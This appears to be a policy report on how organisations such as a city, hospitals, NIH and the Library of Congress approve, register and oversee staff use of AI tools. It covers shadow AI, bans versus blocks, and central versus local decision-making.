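A catalogue of approved tools avoids repeat reviews. If the parks department wants a transcription tool that the library already uses, the committee only needs to examine what is different about the new use. KPMG recommends a menu of vetted tools for each type of job. Tampa General Hospital in Florida keeps a catalogue of its tools that contain AI and sends only new ones to a monthly governance group, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Tampa General Hospital’s Thoughtful Approach to Pursuing AI Advances*. Subcommittees do the detailed work before the group votes.

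UCI Health, a hospital system in California, puts every AI proposal through the same process. *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, describes a long supplier questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias, followed by review by a committee that includes doctors, nurses, lawyers and operations managers. This makes it harder for a risky tool that looks routine to escape scrutiny, but the people who examine diagnostic tools must also spend time on simple drafting tools.

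A catalogue of approved AI tools is misleading if it lists only product names. A tool that is safe for press releases may not be safe for payroll, so each entry should give the permitted data and tasks. Someone also has to recheck the entry when the supplier adds a feature.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is building a shared platform for deploying AI that includes rules on data and spending. Will reported in October 2026 that Joe Croghan, an NIH informatics official, said leaving this until later would be "like herding cats". A committee could examine the platform's shared controls once and then review only what each new tool adds. Building such a platform takes money and skilled staff, and a mistake in its permissions could expose every tool that runs on it.

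### Trying a tool before deciding

A test environment lets a team try a tool on invented or public data, away from live systems. Some ideas fail there, so the committee doesn't have to examine them. Croghan said AI had helped NIH see ideas fail within days instead of months.

The Library of Congress has experimented with machine learning since 2018 and tests AI before adopting it. The library says its innovation team uses a three-phase planning framework with worksheets and workshops. But the test programme now has a queue. Natalie Buda Smith, the library's director of digital strategy, said "we often have too many proposals", and that the library can support only a limited number because it gives each one a lot of help. That help includes an "AI ops" role, which handles the operational work for staff who are building something.

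The library could accept more proposals by giving each one less help, but staff without technical skills might then give up. It could also let teams run a short first test themselves, using the worksheets, and reserve its specialists for the proposals that pass.

An AI tool that passes its test also needs a platform to run on. In March 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, asked for an extra $5.4 million for a central AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The library would use the platform to develop and manage models that analyse legislative data and help organise its collections.

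Test data can also be too tidy. An agent that compares invented quotations perfectly may fail on a crooked scan with the delivery charge written in the margin. Provisional approval deals with this by giving a few people access to the tool for real work, with limited data, until a set date.

Provisional approvals create more work later, when they come up for renewal. Suppose standing rules approve 14 of the city's 20 monthly requests, but six of those approvals last only six months. From the seventh month, six renewals arrive each month along with six new committee cases. If the committee has to decide all 12 but can decide only eight, its backlog grows by four a month. If four of every six teams have stopped using their tools by then, only two renewals arrive each month and the backlog holds steady.

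Access has to end automatically on the expiry date, or provisional approval becomes permanent as soon as people forget about it. The office should also start renewal early, because a team that has rebuilt its work around a tool will be tempted to continue with a personal account if its access lapses.

### What a deadline can and cannot do

A decision deadline makes delay visible and gives applicants something to rely on, but it does not add reviewers. If the original committee had to answer all 20 monthly requests within 30 days, it would still decide only eight, and the other 12 would miss the deadline. Treating a missed deadline as approval would give the city 12 unexamined tools a month, while treating it as refusal would turn down 12 teams a month without anyone having read their requests.

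A better rule would set what happens after the deadline according to risk. A low-risk tool could get provisional approval but no access to confidential data, while any other request would go to a named senior official, who must decide it or give the team a new date. The office should count the time from the first request. Otherwise it could meet every deadline by returning forms with questions, because each resubmission would restart the time limit, as happens with the three-day limit in the Medicare pilot.

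### Finding the tools already in use

A register of agents lists each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and expiry date. It would let the city find the laptop agent when its creator moves to the parks department, or identify every affected team when a supplier has a breach. Outsiders may also ask for this information. In 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospital chief executives for a list of all the commercial decision-making tools they used and each tool's purpose, according to Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University.

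Maintaining a register is harder than announcing one. In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research company, only 29% of hospital respondents had introduced and enforced policies on AI inventories and sign-offs, and 22% said they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

A register that relies on people remembering to fill it in will soon be out of date. The city can instead give an agent a login only once it has an entry, and close the login when the entry expires. This still misses agents that run under an employee's own login. To find those, the office can ask employees or scan computers, for example with the open detector that Canale and Soulis built.

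Asking staff about their AI use works only if they can answer honestly without risk. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. KPMG recommends making it safe for staff to share how they use AI, and rewarding responsible innovation. Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, does not penalise staff for using shadow AI, according to TechTarget. It gives staff an email address, a digital help service and an online hub for questions and suggestions.

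An office that asks staff to disclose the AI tools they use should prepare to review them. If staff report 40 tools and standing rules settle 70% of them, the committee will need a month and a half to review the other 12. The office also has to tell teams at once whether they may keep using their tools while they wait. If it takes away every tool that people report, few will report one again.

The promise of amnesty should cover the unapproved use itself but not the sale of residents' data, and it cannot remove a legal duty to tell people about a leak. Some staff may also delay disclosing until the next amnesty, so the city would do better to accept disclosures all year.

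### Bans, blocks and approved alternatives

A ban is a written rule, while a block is software that stops people from reaching a tool. People who argue about whether prohibition works often confuse the two.

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, conclude that prohibition leaves the risk close to where it started. Their result comes from a model. It estimates the gap in protection, meaning the share that an organisation cannot enforce when employees use their own accounts:

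gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × c)

Here c is the share of seven kinds of technical control that the organisation uses. One such control is software that detects confidential files leaving the network. With a written ban and no technical controls, c is zero and the gap is 77%. The gap falls to 47% with three controls and 8% with all seven.

The ban achieves nothing in this model because Bello and Hastings assume it comes without technical controls. Software that blocks AI websites is one of their seven controls, so the model supports blocking alongside other controls. They say that they chose the parameters and that the results show the direction of effects rather than their measured size.

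Studies of real behaviour give some support to the view that written rules are weak. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) studied people who used ChatGPT at work. Their use differed little between types of employer policy, although having a policy improved their knowledge of how the service handled their data. In interviews for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind and low-vision software professionals described secret use of generative AI at companies that banned it. Some of them had more to lose from a ban than most employees, because AI helped them with tasks that their other software made slow.

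*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. However, countries differ in many other ways, and a national restriction is not much like an employer's rule. These researchers had no security product to sell, but they compared people, employers or countries with one another and did not follow one organisation before and after a ban.

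The before-and-after figures come from Netskope, which sells blocking software. Its average customer blocks ten AI services. In a year, the number of AI services that Netskope tracked grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average number in use per organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope credits the blocks for this small rise, but most of the new services may never have attracted these employees. An employee blocked from one chatbot can also paste the same file into another that is allowed.

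Netskope's figures on accounts are more useful for judging approved alternatives. The first two columns cover October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). The last comes from a later Netskope report, published in mid-2026, and its first two percentages follow by addition:

| Share of AI users who used | Start of the first period | End of the first period | Mid-2026 |
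|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 78% | 47% | 44% |
| Accounts managed by their organisation | 25% | 62% | 70% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 14% |

Netskope says the shift away from personal accounts ended around March 2026 and has since slightly reversed. Similarly, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), a report for Akamai, another security company, says that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place on personal accounts.

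The table also shows that 16% of people with a managed account used a personal one as well at the start (4 ÷ 25), compared with 15% a year later and 20% in mid-2026. So most people who have an approved account seem to use only that one, at least where Netskope can observe them. Netskope's data would not include use on a personal phone, which may help explain why Gartner's survey found far more people using both.

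An approved tool has to be good enough to replace the unapproved one. In a survey of healthcare staff cited by EMARKETER, about a third of those who used unapproved AI said they had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked functions they wanted. Mount Sinai is extending secure access to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini through employees' ordinary work login, so that using them is easier than paying for a personal tool. Its chief AI officer, Girish Nadkarni, did not say how far unapproved use had fallen.

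The US State Department supplies its own chatbot, StateChat, and teaches new foreign service officers which AI tools they may use and how. Gray Barrett, an official there, estimates that StateChat saves each user about two hours a week. A department that banned AI tools would lose that time unless employees broke the ban.

Blocks are still worthwhile for services that have no safe use at work, and for data that must never leave the organization. Samsung's engineers leaked source code after the company allowed ChatGPT, so permitting a tool without controls on data can also lead to leaks. Bello and Hastings also describe a community bank where, in 2026, an employee uploaded customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. Because the employee used a personal device, a block on the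 bank's network might not have prevented the leak. Limiting who could obtain the customer records would have been more likely to prevent it.

### Central and local control

Supporters of central control point to risks that no single team can see. Eight departments might each accept a small chance of a leak from the same supplier without realising that one breach would expose all eight. Each might also buy 25 licences at $30 per licence per month, for a combined $72,000 a year. A joint contract at a 20% discount would save them $14,400 a year.

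Supporters of local control reply that central staff do not know the work. A security specialist can find out where a chatbot stores its data, but the purchasing officers know whether it handles delivery charges correctly. Nadkarni adds that hospitals designed AI governance for predictive systems, "one use case at a time", and that this does not work for generative AI. A committee can approve a system that predicts infections for that one use, but it could not examine each of the hundreds of tasks for which staff can use a chatbot.

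Organisations divide the authority differently. Duke-Margolis found that either a health system's top leadership or individual business owners may make the final decision to buy AI. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a guide for academic medical centres, favours a central body with the authority and budget to prioritise, fund and terminate projects. The power to terminate matters because a central office that can only approve projects will accumulate tools that nobody uses or checks.

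The strongest arguments on each side concern different decisions, so the city can divide them accordingly:

| Decision | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts and terms on data | Centre | One breach or bad contract can affect every department |
| Which data may never enter an AI tool | Centre | The legal duties apply to the whole city |
| Logins and permissions for agents | Centre | An agent can reach systems that other teams depend on |
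| Which permitted tasks to use a tool for | Local team | The team knows where it saves time |
| How to check the results | Local team, to a central minimum | Good checks depend on the work |
| When to stop using a tool | Either | The team sees poor results first, and the centre sees security problems first |

Local approvers can also take over some of the committee's cases. If ten departments each had a trained approver who decided one case a month under central rules, the city could decide 18 cases a month instead of eight. The city would have to pay for their training and time, and approvers might decide similar requests differently.

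A local approver may also want the tool as much as the applicant does, or work for the manager who asked for it. Separation of duties applies here too, so the parks department's approver could decide the library's requests, and the central office could re-examine a sample each quarter. Teams should also have to declare earlier refusals so they cannot take the same request from one approver to the next.

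### What the central office should measure

The median decision time can hide long committee delays. If the office approves 14 of 20 requests by rule within a day and the committee takes nine months to decide the other six, the median is one day. The office should report decision times for the two routes separately, along with the age of the oldest request still waiting.

The share of requests decided by standing rule measures how much work the rules save the committee. In the city's case, this share has to exceed 60% before the backlog can fall. But an office could reach 100% by approving everything, so it should also publish how often later checks find that a request did not fit the rule used to decide it.

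The number of unapproved tools found is hard to interpret because it also rises when the office searches harder or when people feel safer reporting them. A city that finds 15 tools one year and 40 the next may have more unapproved tools in use or a better scanner. Repeating the same scan and anonymous survey each year would make the figures comparable, and counting users as well as tools would show whether people are switching from unapproved tools to a new approved one.

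Incidents matter most but are usually too few to show a trend. A drop from four leaks one year to two the next could easily be chance. The office should also record near misses, note whether each case involved an approved tool, and compare the numbers for approved and unapproved tools with how much people used each.
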